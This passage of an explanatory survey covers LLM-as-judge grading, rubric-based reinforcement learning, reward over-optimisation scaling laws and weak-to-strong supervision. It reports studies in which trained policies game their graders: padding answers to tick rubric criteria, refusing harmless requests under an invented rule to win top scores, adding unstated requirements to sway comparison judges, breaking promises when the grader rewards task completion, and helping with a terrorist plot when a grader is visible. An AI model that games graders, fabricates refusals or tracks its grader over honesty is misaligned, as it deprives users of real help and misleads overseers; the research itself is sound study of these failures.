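Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give a stronger reason for doubt. They used the same collection of rubrics and compared graders with the majority verdict of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. A 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model agreed with this panel on only 62% of medical criteria and 68% of science criteria. It was far too lenient, wrongly marking 37% of the medical criteria as met and 1% as unmet. GPT-OSS-20B, a smaller model from OpenAI, agreed with the panel about 90% of the time on both subjects. Size alone therefore doesn't make a grader reliable.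 The two papers' figures needn't match, because they graded different answers and compared the graders with different judges.

Mahmoud and colleagues sorted the graders' mistakes during training into three types. A grader may accept an answer that meets only part of a criterion. In the nosebleed example, it might mark the first criterion as met when the answer mentions pinching the nose but not leaning forward. A grader may also credit a claim the answer never makes, or accept something that is merely on the right topic. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many mistakes as the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, but the three types occurred in almost the same proportions.

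Narrowing the task with a rubric helps weak judges. When Gunjal and colleagues trained policies with judges of different sizes, rubrics helped with every judge. They helped most with the 7-billion-parameter judge, which went from being the worst to nearly matching the larger ones.

### Rubrics for code and computer use

A rubric can also substitute for tests when nobody has written any. Raghavendra and colleagues had an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.5 explore a software project and write roughly 20 criteria for fixing a reported problem. The criteria covered the size of the change, the requirements, the expected behaviour and forms of cheating such as weakening the existing tests. GPT-5 then graded proposed fixes against these criteria without running any code.

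The researchers tried this on 500 real problems, with 16 attempts at each by the model Qwen3-Coder. Choosing an attempt at random solved 39.6% of the problems, choosing the one with the highest rubric score solved 54.2%, and a perfect choice would have solved 65.6%. Choosing with tests written by the same kind of agent solved 49.0%. The rubric scores also largely agreed with the project's real tests. For attempts by another model, Qwen3-32B, a randomly chosen fix that passed those tests would outscore a randomly chosen failure about 89% of the time.

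Some disagreements between the tests and the rubric reflected real flaws in the fix. When a fix passed the tests but got a low rubric score, GPT-5 reviewed the objections and judged 54% worthwhile, mostly because the fix had missed the underlying cause or an unusual case. The rest included demands for one particular way of fixing the problem. However, GPT-5 was reviewing its own marking. The researchers also used the rubrics only to choose between finished fixes, and did not test whether they would remain reliable as a training reward.

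Agents that operate a computer are harder to check, because the evidence may be in a single screenshot among hundreds. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a grader for web tasks such as shopping or booking a table. It writes its rubric before seeing what the agent did, because a model that writes and marks a rubric at the same time tends to fit the criteria to the agent's behaviour. For each criterion, the grader selects the most relevant screenshots and gives them priority over the agent's own account.

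The grader scores the agent's work separately from the result. An agent that finds the right product but is stopped by a login page can get full marks for its work, although the user still has no product. The rubric also avoids deducting points repeatedly for the consequences of one early mistake.

On 106 tasks labelled by outside annotators, the grader agreed with people about success (a kappa of 0.58) about as well as people agreed with each other (0.53 to 0.57). It passed 8% of the failures and rejected 31% of the successes. This strictness probably suits training, where rewarding a failure can do more harm than missing a success. The grader's design mattered more than the model it used. On a second set of 140 tasks, the grader reached a kappa of 0.64 using GPT-5.2, while moving two older graders to GPT-5.2 raised one from 0.31 to 0.43 and lowered the other from 0.44 to 0.33.

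### Who writes the rubric?

Using a rubric shifts most of the need for a capable judge from grading to writing the rubric. When Raghavendra and colleagues replaced rubrics written by Qwen3-32B with ones written by the leading models, the share of problems solved rose from about 43% to 54%. Replacing GPT-5-mini as the grader with GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting raised the share only from 52.6% to 55.0%, although those two graders are closely related. Rubrics also worked less well when the model writing them couldn't look at the project's code.

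Human expertise still helped in designing a whole grading system. In Rosset and colleagues' study, one expert developed the system over three weeks and 32 experiments. An agent using Claude Opus 4.6 was given the same design principles but none of the prompts. In roughly a day, it built a system that reached about 70% of the expert system's level of agreement with people. The agent made small, cautious changes and missed the larger ones that had helped most. When it started from the expert's finished system, it was able to improve it.

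Written rubrics reduce the need for a capable judge because each question needs only one rubric, however many answers the policy produces. Doctors could write criteria for the 5,000 conversations in HealthBench, but they couldn't read the millions of answers in a training run. An expert can also correct a rubric before training starts.

When a model writes the rubric, more of the circular need for a capable judge remains. A small policy can learn from criteria written by the leading models, but the developer of a leading model has no better model to ask. Reference answers help, but someone has to supply them too. In Gunjal and colleagues' experiments, six models wrote rubrics without reference answers. The best of the resulting policies, trained on GPT-4o's rubrics, scored 34.2%, compared with 35.9% for the policy trained on rubrics written with reference answers.

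### Gaming the checklist

One objection to rubrics is that a policy will learn to satisfy the listed criteria without giving better answers. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a medical policy using GPT-OSS-120B as the grader, then had their panel of three leading models compare it with the original model. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when given the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when judging without it. The trained policy's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much wordier.

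The grader was good, so the rubrics were mostly to blame. About 90% of their weight rewarded answers for including something, and only about 9% for being correct or avoiding a fault. A rubric's author can list the facts an answer should mention, but not every way it might mislead. Faults are also harder for graders to judge. Li and colleagues left penalties out of their rubrics because adding them lowered the HealthBench score from 66.2 to 63.2.

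This casts some doubt on their HealthBench score of 69.3, since that benchmark's criteria also mostly reward answers for what they include. But the policy they trained on science rubrics improved from 38.8% to 58.5% on GPQA-Diamond, where adding material to an answer does not raise the score.

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce the reward for box-ticking. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on medical rubrics, with GPT-4o-mini as the grader. They also regularly had Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much, grade the model's answers to a separate set of questions. The scores from both graders rose until about step 240, when Claude's peaked at 31.2% and began to fall while GPT-4o-mini's kept rising to 72%. Late in training, the answers consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists.

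Their remedy is to ignore a random 30–50% of the criteria at each training step, using the same selection for every answer to a question. If the two criteria about the blood thinner were dropped from the nosebleed rubric, Answer A would score 8/13, or 0.62, and Answer B would score 1. The next time the question came up, different criteria would be dropped. A trick that satisfies one criterion therefore raises the score only some of the time, while a thoroughly good answer scores well on any selection.

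With half the criteria dropped, Claude's average score over the last 200 of 600 steps rose from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine and from 50.4% to 57.4% in science. The answers still got worse after their peak, but more slowly. In science, the score fell by 16.4 points instead of 21.5. The peak hardly changed in medicine, so a developer who could keep checking with the stronger judge would do almost as well by stopping training at the peak.

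Dropping criteria with similar meanings together worked better still, because otherwise the policy can still earn reward for the same trick through a near-copy of a dropped criterion. Giving extra weight to the criteria that best separated a policy's answers lowered the medical score to 27.0%, below the score with no remedy. Yang and colleagues suggest that this weighting puts the most pressure on the criteria the policy is learning to exploit. Dropout spreads the pressure more evenly, but only over the written criteria, so it can't penalise a mistake that the rubric doesn't mention.

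## What happens when a model is trained hard against an imperfect judge?

A policy trained hard against an imperfect judge usually improves at first and then gets worse, while the judge's scores keep rising. This pattern is called over-optimisation, and the Rubric Dropout experiments are one example. It is a case of Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

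### Why being right on average isn't enough

Suppose a judge scores answers from 0 to 10 and gets all but one in every 1,000 exactly right. The exception is a worthless answer containing an odd phrase that makes the judge give it a 10, while genuine answers never get more than 9. On the starting model's outputs, the judge's average error is 0.01 points, so it would pass almost any test.

Suppose a developer uses this judge to pick the best of several answers (best-of-n sampling). With 16 answers, the judge picks a worthless one 1.6% of the time. With 1,000 it does so 63% of the time, and with 5,000 more than 99%. Errors in the other direction would do little harm, because if the phrase made the judge give a good answer a 0, the developer would get the next best one.

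Reinforcement learning finds upward errors even more effectively, because each update makes a phrase that has fooled the judge more common.

The mathematics of a single training step shows why a good average is so little protection. Ye and Benton, in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), estimate how much one step against a proxy judge changes the reward that a more trusted judge would give:

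$$\Delta J \approx \eta \; \mathbb{E}\big[R_{\text{trusted}} \cdot A_{\text{proxy}}\big]$$

Here $A_{\text{proxy}}$ is the advantage calculated from the proxy judge's scores, $\eta$ is the step size, and the average is over the policy's current outputs. If the two judges' scores are positively correlated, the next step should raise the trusted judge's scores. But every step changes the outputs, so a correlation measured before training is weak evidence of whether step 500 will help. In the experiments, the correlation fell during training. Sometimes the trusted judge's scores fell while the correlation was still positive. The formula doesn't predict this because it is only an approximation.

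Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, called reward models a "vibe check" in 2024, contrasting them with the real objective of winning a game of Go. When a policy's score from a reward model keeps rising, the policy may only have learned to produce the features that the model rewards, without giving better answers.

### The first measured law

Researchers had often seen over-optimisation, but measuring it with human judges would have taken a huge number of labels. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT as the gold judge. It compared 100,000 pairs of outputs, and they used 90,000 of these comparisons to train proxy judges with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against each proxy, using either best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning, and scored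 the results with the gold judge.

They plotted the gold score against the policy's distance from the starting model. The penalty in RLHF uses the logarithm of how much more likely the policy has made an output. The average of that logarithm over the policy's outputs is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, and its square root is the distance $d$. For best-of-n sampling, the divergence depends only on the number of answers:

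$$d^2 = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

Gao and colleagues found that two simple formulas fitted the gold scores well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \ln d)$$

The starting model's average score is set to 0. The constant $a$ describes how fast the policy improves, and $b$ describes how fast the judge's errors reduce that improvement. Both depend on the judge and the method.

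Take best-of-n sampling with $a = 1$ and $b = 0.25$, values chosen for easy arithmetic.

| Distance $d$ | Divergence $d^2$ | Answers to choose from | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | about 6 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 4 | about 147 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 9 | about 22,000 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 16 | about 24 million | 0 |

The slope of the curve is $a - 2bd$, so the peak is at $d = a/2b = 2$, and its height is $a^2/4b = 1$. A developer who went past the peak and let the judge choose from 24 million answers would get one no better than a random answer from the starting model. Halving $b$ would double both the height of the peak and the value of $d$ where it occurs.

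The curve for reinforcement learning peaks at the distance $d$ where $\ln d = a/b - 1$, and the gold score there is $b \cdot d$. With $a = 1$ and $b = 0.5$, the peak is at a distance of about 2.72, with a gold score of about 1.36. After the peak, the curve falls more gradually than the best-of-n curve.

The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Results for single questions are much less regular than the averages. One example used the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" and a small proxy of 12 million parameters. The best of 10 answers was "A sponge", which the proxy scored 0.23 and the gold judge 0.48. The best of 100 was about a tornado, with scores of 0.90 and −0.34. The best of 30,000 was about a pothole, which the proxy scored 0.95 and the gold judge 0.55, higher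 than the sponge. The gold judge's scores were correct only because the experiment defined them that way.

Larger proxies gave higher peaks and slower declines. More labels helped too, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. The researchers tried only two policy sizes, 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger policy gained less because it started out better, but both peaked at about the same distance, with about the same gap between the proxy's score and the gold judge's.

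The usual penalty for drifting from the starting model raised the proxy's score at a given distance from that model but left the gold score unchanged, so in effect it only stopped training earlier. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may depend heavily on the training settings.

### Why the true score falls

Ordinary noise can't explain the fall. Suppose a proxy's score is the true score plus random noise, and the true score and the noise follow bell curves of equal width. An answer with a proxy score 4 points above average will then have a true score about 2 points above average, because half of its apparent advantage is noise. Choosing answers with higher proxy scores still raises the true score, but by less than the proxy score rises.

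The fall happens only if the proxy's errors get worse as the policy moves. In the proxy's training data, longer answers might nearly always be better, so the proxy learns to reward length. Training then produces answers longer than any in that data, and the rule no longer holds for them. Gao and colleagues think errors of this kind account for most of $b$, which would explain why $b$ shrinks as the proxy gets larger and more robust.

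"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" did not expect the models in its experiments to be capable of a third kind of failure, in which the policy actively manipulates the judge. It warned that its formulas might break down once models could do this.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits methods such as DPO, which don't use a separate reward model. These methods have the same problem because the policy can over-optimise against the preference labels themselves.

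*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) used a gold judge with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. It found that performance grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and $K$ is the divergence the policy is allowed. This curve levels off where Gao and colleagues' curves turn down, but it has a similar practical meaning. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm of $M$, up to a constant factor, moving further gains nothing without more labels, and the labels soon run out. Doubling the useful divergence means squaring the number of comparisons, for example from 10,000 to 100 million, and raises performance by only about 41%.

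### Judges that reason

The proxies in these experiments gave a score without reasoning first. A judge that reasons before scoring does better on most benchmarks for judges, so it might also be harder to exploit. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested this using a design like Gao and colleagues' but much stronger models.

Their gold judge was GPT-OSS-120B, which scored answers to a wide range of requests from 0 to 9. Its instructions included a rule against answers designed to win high scores, because policies had produced such answers in early trials. The researchers trained Qwen3 models on about 164,000 of its scores. Some of these judges, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, learned to give the score directly. Others, with up to 8 billion, first learned to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning and then practised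 by reinforcement learning. If the gold judge's score was $s$ and the prediction was $\hat{s}$, the judge earned

$$r = 1 - \frac{(\hat{s} - s)^2}{81}$$

so missing by three points still earned 0.89.

Three policies, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B, then trained against these judges for up to 1,200 steps. Nearly every policy ended up with almost full marks from the judge that trained it. But when that judge didn't reason, the gold judge's scores rose and then collapsed. A larger judge delayed the collapse and raised the peak, but even the one with 14 billion parameters didn't prevent it, and neither did a penalty for drifting from the starting model. With the main reasoning judges, the gold judge's scores kept rising.

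The table compares this outcome with how well each judge agreed with the gold judge on a fixed set of answers before the policies were trained. An agreement score of 100 is perfect, and 0 is the level expected by chance.

| Judge used in training | Agreement on the fixed test | Gold judge's scores for the policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14 billion, no reasoning | 87.8 | Rose, then collapsed |
| 14 billion, no reasoning, with rubrics from the gold judge | 89.7 | Rose, then collapsed |
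| 4 billion, reasoning learned from the gold judge | 85.9 | Kept rising |
| 8 billion, reasoning learned from the gold judge | 89.3 | Kept rising |
| 4 billion, reasoning learned only by reinforcement learning | 85.1 | Failed to reach high levels |
| 8 billion, reasoning learned only by reinforcement learning | 86.0 | Failed to reach high levels |

The fixed test was almost useless for predicting which judge would withstand training. A developer who relied on it would have picked the judge with rubrics, and the policies exploited that judge. The two 4-billion-parameter judges differed by less than a point on the test, yet they led to opposite results in training.

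Access to the gold judge's reasoning made the difference. A judge that had seen only the gold judge's scores, and had to work out its own reasoning, was about as easy to exploit as one that didn't reason. More reasoning also helped. The researchers trained 8-billion-parameter judges on shorter versions of the gold judge's reasoning, and those that averaged 43 or 200 tokens per verdict produced weaker policies than the one that averaged 982.

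So far, this looks like a success for reasoning judges. Then the researchers read what the policies had written.

The Llama policy trained with the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge learned to refuse harmless requests, make up a rule that forbade them, and add comments praising the refusal, as if someone else had already assessed it. When a user asked for an essay about habits that lead to success, the policy replied that it wasn't allowed to write essays. The gold judge accepted the invented rule and gave the refusal a 9. The researchers checked more than 100 outputs, and all of them used this strategy. The scores had risen slowly until somewhere between steps 700 and 1,000 and then shot up, probably because the policy had started using the strategy. Rewriting the gold judge's instructions to warn against this exact pattern didn't help.

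The trick also worked on a judge that had played no part in the training. On Arena-Hard, a widely used benchmark, GPT-4.1 compares a model's answers with those of a baseline model. The Llama policy won 89.6% of the creative-writing comparisons against Gemini 2.0 Flash, just ahead of DeepSeek-R1 (89.2%) and not far behind OpenAI's o3 (92.4%), although it had only 8 billion parameters and wasn't producing real writing. On the benchmark's harder technical prompts, it won 39.1%. The two Qwen policies did worse here than the Llama policy, and the researchers suspect the starting models explain the difference.

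Another Llama policy, trained with a reasoning judge that compared pairs of answers, scored well on both parts (90.8% and 86.2%). It added requirements that the user never stated and that its own answer met. GPT-4.1 tended to treat these requirements as real and mark down the other model's answer for not meeting them.

This is close to the failure that Gao and colleagues had left out, and a fairly small policy produced it. Training that reinforced whatever text raised the score would be enough to explain the results, whether or not the policy intended to deceive anyone.

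Liu and colleagues think the gold judge's reasoning mattered because detailed supervision works better than scores alone. But a judge trained to reason like the gold judge may also learn its weaknesses, so that a trick that works on one works on the other. The judges trained without that reasoning had different weaknesses, and the gold judge could detect tricks that exploited them. If so, models trained against the reasoning judges still over-optimised, but in ways the gold judge couldn't detect. The experiments don't settle which explanation is right, and both could be. In either case, a gold judge that resembles the proxy is a poor test of whether training has helped.

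### Refreshing the judge

The obvious remedy is the one already common in RLHF, updating the judge with new labels on the policy's latest outputs. Gao and colleagues worked out what their formula implies for this. If the policy covers a total distance $d$ in $k$ equal stages, with a fresh judge for each, the gold score becomes

$$R = d\,(a - b \ln d + b \ln k)$$

With $a = 1$, $b = 0.5$ and $d = 2.72$, one judge gives 1.36. Refreshing the judge to make four stages adds $0.5 \times 2.72 \times \ln 4$, or about 1.88, for a total of about 3.24. This assumes that each new judge is as good on the latest outputs as the first was on the original ones, and that the stages' distances add up.

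Ye and Benton tested how well refreshing works and how much expert help it needs, for tasks where experts give good judgments but can give only a few. Qwen3-8B learned to write short stories of about 1,000 words, with Claude Opus 4.1 as the expert. Claude Haiku 4.5 learned to plan the first experiment for a proposed AI alignment project, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the expert. In both cases, the proxy judge started as the same model as the policy.

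They measured success by the performance gap recovered, the share of the possible improvement that a cheaper method achieves:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{score with the cheaper method} - \text{score before training}}{\text{score with the best supervision} - \text{score before training}}$$

Under the best supervision, the expert graded every output in training, on the order of 100,000 of them. This raised the scores the expert gave by 39 points for stories and 18 points for research plans. A method that raised the story score by 31 points would recover about 80% of the gap.

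A judge as weak as the policy, given the same instructions as the expert, recovered 8% of the gap for stories (roughly 3 points) and 39% for research plans (roughly 7 points). Even these results needed some help from the expert. It checked the policy every 50 to 100 steps because the researchers could not otherwise have known when to stop, and they kept the version from just before the policy's scores began to fall.

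Changing the judge's prompt was the way to refresh it that needed the least expert grading. Every time the policy began to over-optimise, the expert graded some new outputs, and a strong model turned the expert's comments into a rubric. For stories, this recovered up to 35% of the gap using about 3,000 expert gradings, some 50 times fewer than the best supervision used. Almost all of the gain came from the first rubric. For research plans, rubrics did no better than the original prompt. Complete examples of the expert's grading were mostly worse than rubrics because the policy exploited them faster, but giving the judge separate examples for each story prompt also recovered about 35% of the gap.

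Fine-tuning the judge on the expert's written assessments worked much better. In the version for stories that used the most assessments, the judge learned from 20,000 before training began and 10,000 more every 800 steps. This recovered the whole gap with a third as many expert gradings as the best supervision. The version that used the fewest started with 3,000 and added 1,500 every 500 steps, and it recovered about 80% of the gap with up to 20 times fewer gradings. For research plans, fine-tuning recovered the whole gap with 10 times fewer gradings.

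The expert's comments were more useful than its scores. When the researchers trained a judge to predict only the scores, on as much data as the most expensive version used, the policy began to over-optimise within 200 steps of every refresh. But a judge trained on only the comments did as well as one trained on both. A score of 60 out of 100 applies to a single story, while comments about stiff dialogue or an ending that comes from nowhere describe flaws that the judge may also find in new stories.

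Ye and Benton's result agrees with Liu and colleagues', since in both experiments a judge held up better after learning from a stronger model's reasoning. It also shares the same weakness, because the expert that taught the judge also measured the policy's improvement. Full recovery of the gap therefore means that the policy satisfied Claude Opus as well as a directly trained policy would have. It doesn't establish that human editors would like the stories or that alignment researchers would want to run the experiments. Ye and Benton list the use of a model as the expert among their limitations, and they ran each method only once or twice.

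### Policies that learn to track their grader

Training against a flawed judge can also change what a policy does on other tasks. In a well-known example, a program was rewarded for collecting a coin in a video game. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the program learned to run to the right. It seemed to have learned the intended goal until somebody moved the coin and the program still ran to the right.

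A model can learn to pursue the judge's approval instead of the goal its developers intended. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) uses "reward-seeking" for the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. A reward-seeking model and one that does what its developers want behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. To tell them apart, one has to make what the grader rewards conflict with what the developers want.

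Simply telling a model what its grader rewards doesn't work well, because a capable model may recognise the test and change its behaviour. The researchers therefore changed the model's beliefs through further training.

1. A model writes thousands of documents, such as news articles and internal memos, describing a world in which OpenAI's grader prefers one style of Python code and users prefer another.
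2. The researchers fine-tune one copy of the model on these documents.
3. They fine-tune a second copy on documents in which the two preferences are swapped.
4. Both copies then do the same programming tasks. If each uses the style its documents say the grader likes, the model is following the grader.

The styles were harmless choices such as single or double quotation marks. To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of GPT-OSS-120B, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version was trained to please.

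They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run without safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions followed the grader more than earlier ones. When the documents set two other parties against each other, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, the results changed little over the run, so the models hadn't just become more responsive to documents in general.

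Another test involved honesty. The model made its supervisor a promise and later could complete its task only by breaking that promise.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when documents said the grader rewards completing the task | Broke the promise when documents said the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

In each case, the documents said that OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite of what the grader rewarded. The late version was therefore more honest than the early one when it believed honesty would be rewarded, and much less honest when it didn't. An evaluation that visibly rewarded honesty would have made the late version look like the better model.

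Training a model to exploit flawed tests had a similar effect. In a version of GPT-OSS-120B that had learned to do this, the average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points.

These versions of o3 are not the model that OpenAI released, and the researchers measured reward-seeking only on coding tasks and a few related ones. They also can't rule out that some unnoticed difference between the documents favoured the grader.

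Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an Anthropic experiment from August 2026 that suggests a habit of cheating may not spread to ordinary conversations. Researchers deliberately trained a version of Claude on the worst training tasks they could find, many of them faulty or impossible. It learned to cheat on graded tasks, but it still refused to help with a terrorist plot when an ordinary user asked. It complied only when the prompt said that it would be graded and the grader was clearly visible, which is worrying for any situation that resembles a test.

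### Why the habit spreads

A trait can become more common in training without anyone rewarding it directly. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes this with the Price equation, which biologists use to study natural selection. If the outputs themselves stay the same and only their probabilities change, then

$$T_{t+1} - T_t = \text{Cov}(\omega_t, s)$$

where $T_t$ is the average level of the trait at step $t$, $s$ is how strongly an output shows the trait, and $\omega_t$ is the factor by which the update multiplies that output's probability.

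Suppose 20% of a policy's outputs involve working out what the grader will reward, and an update makes those outputs 10% more likely. The others must become 2.5% less likely for the probabilities to add up to 1. The share of outputs with this trait rises from 20% to 22%, so the covariance is 0.22 − 0.20, or 0.02. The trait can become more common without having caused the higher rewards, as long as it occurs more often in the outputs that received them.

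Reward-seeking has an advantage over narrower tricks because it can raise rewards on many kinds of task. Working out what the grader rewards can help a model score well on both coding tasks and stories, while a way of fooling one set of unit tests is useless for stories. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, gives a mathematical framework for measuring the pressures that make a trait more common. It predicts that, for the same amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments. A simpler model in *Physics of RL* leads to the same hypothesis. In that model, reward-seeking can take over even if it starts out very rare, provided the training is varied enough.

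This makes reward-seeking harder to remove than the habit of running to the right. Putting coins in different places would have corrected that program, because running right would no longer have earned the reward. More varied tasks don't correct a reward-seeking policy this way, since it gets full marks on any task where it correctly predicts the grader's preferences. Højmark and colleagues point out that training against the policy's bad behaviour may just teach it more about what the grader rewards.

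## Can a weaker judge grade a stronger model?

A weaker judge can grade a stronger model when a good answer is easy to check, or when somebody supplies the right answer or points out the flaw. Without such help, judges do badly on questions they couldn't have answered themselves. This is a particular problem for developers whose policy is already the strongest model. The most successful remedies for over-optimisation relied on a judge stronger than the policy, as when Claude Opus taught Ye and Benton's proxy judges, and these developers have no such judge.

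### When checking is easier than producing

Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,633 takes some work. Someone who tries each prime number in turn will fail 23 times before reaching 89. Checking the answer, 89 × 97, takes one multiplication, so someone who couldn't find the factors could still check them. Similarly, one input that makes a program give the wrong output proves that the program has a fault, even to someone who can't read the code.

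A short proof is easy to check because a reader can examine every step, but a long argument with one hidden flaw is much harder to check. Suppose a reader notices a real flaw 80% of the time and wrongly objects to 1% of sound steps.

| Length of the argument | Chance of an objection if it is sound | Chance of an objection if one step is flawed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 steps | 5% | 81% |
| 100 steps | 63% | 93% |

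An objection is strong evidence of a flaw in the short argument but very weak evidence of one in the long argument, even though the reader is equally good at judging each step in both.

The quality of a research plan depends on what would happen if somebody carried it out. A plan can be clear and careful, with no faulty step to find, and still be designed to measure the wrong thing. The judge may need to know the field as well as the planner does to notice this.

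### Must the judge be able to solve the problem?

In *From Calculation to Adjudication*, Stephan, Zhu and colleagues (2024) gave language models two solutions to a mathematics problem and asked which, if any, were right. One of the best judges, Llama 3.1 70B, gave the correct verdict on 90% of school problems but only 61% of competition problems. The leading judges recognised more than 95% of the cases in which both solutions were right, but had the most trouble noticing when both were wrong.

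When only one solution was right, the judges favoured the model that was better at mathematics overall. If the weaker model had the right answer, their accuracy often fell below 20%. Stephan and colleagues could also predict 70–75% of the verdicts from word choice or grammatical patterns alone, and they suspect that the judges were partly responding to style. This evidence is only suggestive, because better models write differently and are right more often, so style would partly predict even a careful judge's verdicts.

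A bias towards the better model does no harm when the aim is to identify that model, which the large judges did reliably, but it is a serious fault when the judgments are used as a reward. Using a judge to choose between two models' answers raised accuracy by less than one percentage point on average over always using the better model. Having the judge solve the problem too and taking the majority of the three answers worked at least as well.

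Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, checked directly whether each judge could answer the question it was judging. Finance professionals wrote 160 questions with reference answers, spending about an hour on each. One question asks how a telephone lease affects a business's accounts for 2023. The lease runs for two years from April 2023, and the business pays $3,000 at the start and $9,000 after each year. The accounting rule spreads the $21,000 total evenly over the lease, at $10,500 a year, so the expense for the nine months in 2023 is $7,875. A judge that doesn't know this rule might accept $3,000, the amount the business paid that year.

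Experts graded 1,200 answers from six models to these questions and to some mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench. Five of the models then acted as judges. The table gives their agreement with the experts about which of two answers was correct, measured by Cohen's kappa.

| Judge | Had it answered the question correctly? | No reference | Its own answer as reference | Expert's reference |
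|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o | No | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Yes | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | No | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |

The expert's reference raised GPT-4o's agreement from 0.30 to 0.83 on the questions that GPT-4o couldn't answer. These questions are also harder, but the increase suggests that agreement had been low mainly because the judge lacked the answer. With a reference, the small Qwen model could judge better than GPT-4o did without one.

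The reference has to be correct, but a person doesn't have to write it. GPT-4o's answers, once experts had verified them, worked nearly as well as the experts' own. Subtly wrong references were worse than none. This is a practical danger because GPT-4 wrote the reference answers for MT-Bench's 40 mathematics and reasoning questions, and Krumdick and colleagues found that 15 of those answers were wrong or reached the right result by faulty reasoning.

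GPT-4o dates from 2024, and the best models of late 2026 could answer many more of these questions. The same difficulty would remain for harder questions, because the results give no evidence that a better model can judge answers to the questions it still gets wrong. Being able to solve a problem is not enough either, since the judge in Zhou's experiment accepted wrong answers to problems it could solve.

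References also have limits. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) swapped correct references for different ones and found that judges often failed to follow a reference that conflicted with what they had learned in training. A reference can also mislead when many answers are acceptable. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) had judges look for errors in summaries of news articles. Showing the judge the article made its complaints more precise, but adding a correct reference summary removed 82% of that gain.

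For catching errors that contradict a document, a judge's access to the document matters more than its ability. In one example, a user asked what it costs on average to add a second floor to a house, and a system replied that the passages it had retrieved didn't say. The judge flagged no error until it was given the passages, one of which listed a range of $100 to $300 per square foot. On a benchmark of such errors, the best of three judges without the source had a balanced accuracy of 0.587, where 0.5 is chance, while the worst judge with the source reached 0.775. The most expensive judge cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest.

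### Learning from a weaker teacher

If nobody has reference answers or a decisive document, a developer can train the strong model on a weak judge's faulty labels and hope that it becomes more accurate than those labels. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) tested this at OpenAI in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, using a small model to represent the people who will one day have to supervise models more capable than themselves.

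1. The researchers fine-tune a small pretrained model on correct labels for some task.
2. The small model labels new examples, making mistakes.
3. The researchers fine-tune a much larger pretrained model on those labels.

"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" compared a large model trained on a weaker teacher model's labels with the same large model trained on correct labels. It reported the performance gap recovered, which is the fraction of the gap between the teacher's score and the score of the model trained on correct labels that the model trained on the teacher's labels closed.

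The students nearly always beat their teachers. They were tested on 22 language tasks, such as judging sentiment or whether one sentence follows from another. On these, they recovered more than 20% of the gap even with very weak teachers, and the largest students often recovered more than half. On chess puzzles, they recovered over 40% when teacher and student were close in size and almost nothing when the teacher was very small.

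The third task was reward modelling, in which the student learned to predict which of two ChatGPT answers people preferred. Of the three tasks, this is the closest to building a better judge from a worse one, and it gave the poorest results. The students usually recovered about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%. Burns and colleagues concluded that ordinary RLHF would probably work poorly for models that exceed human ability.

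The researchers think the large model succeeds because it already understands the task from pretraining, so the labels only have to indicate which task to do. The teacher's mistakes may also be harder to learn than the correct rule, and larger students did copy fewer of their teacher's errors than smaller students. The researchers also tried an extra training term that rewards the student for being confident in its own answers, even when they contradict the labels. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, this raised the share of the gap recovered on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%.

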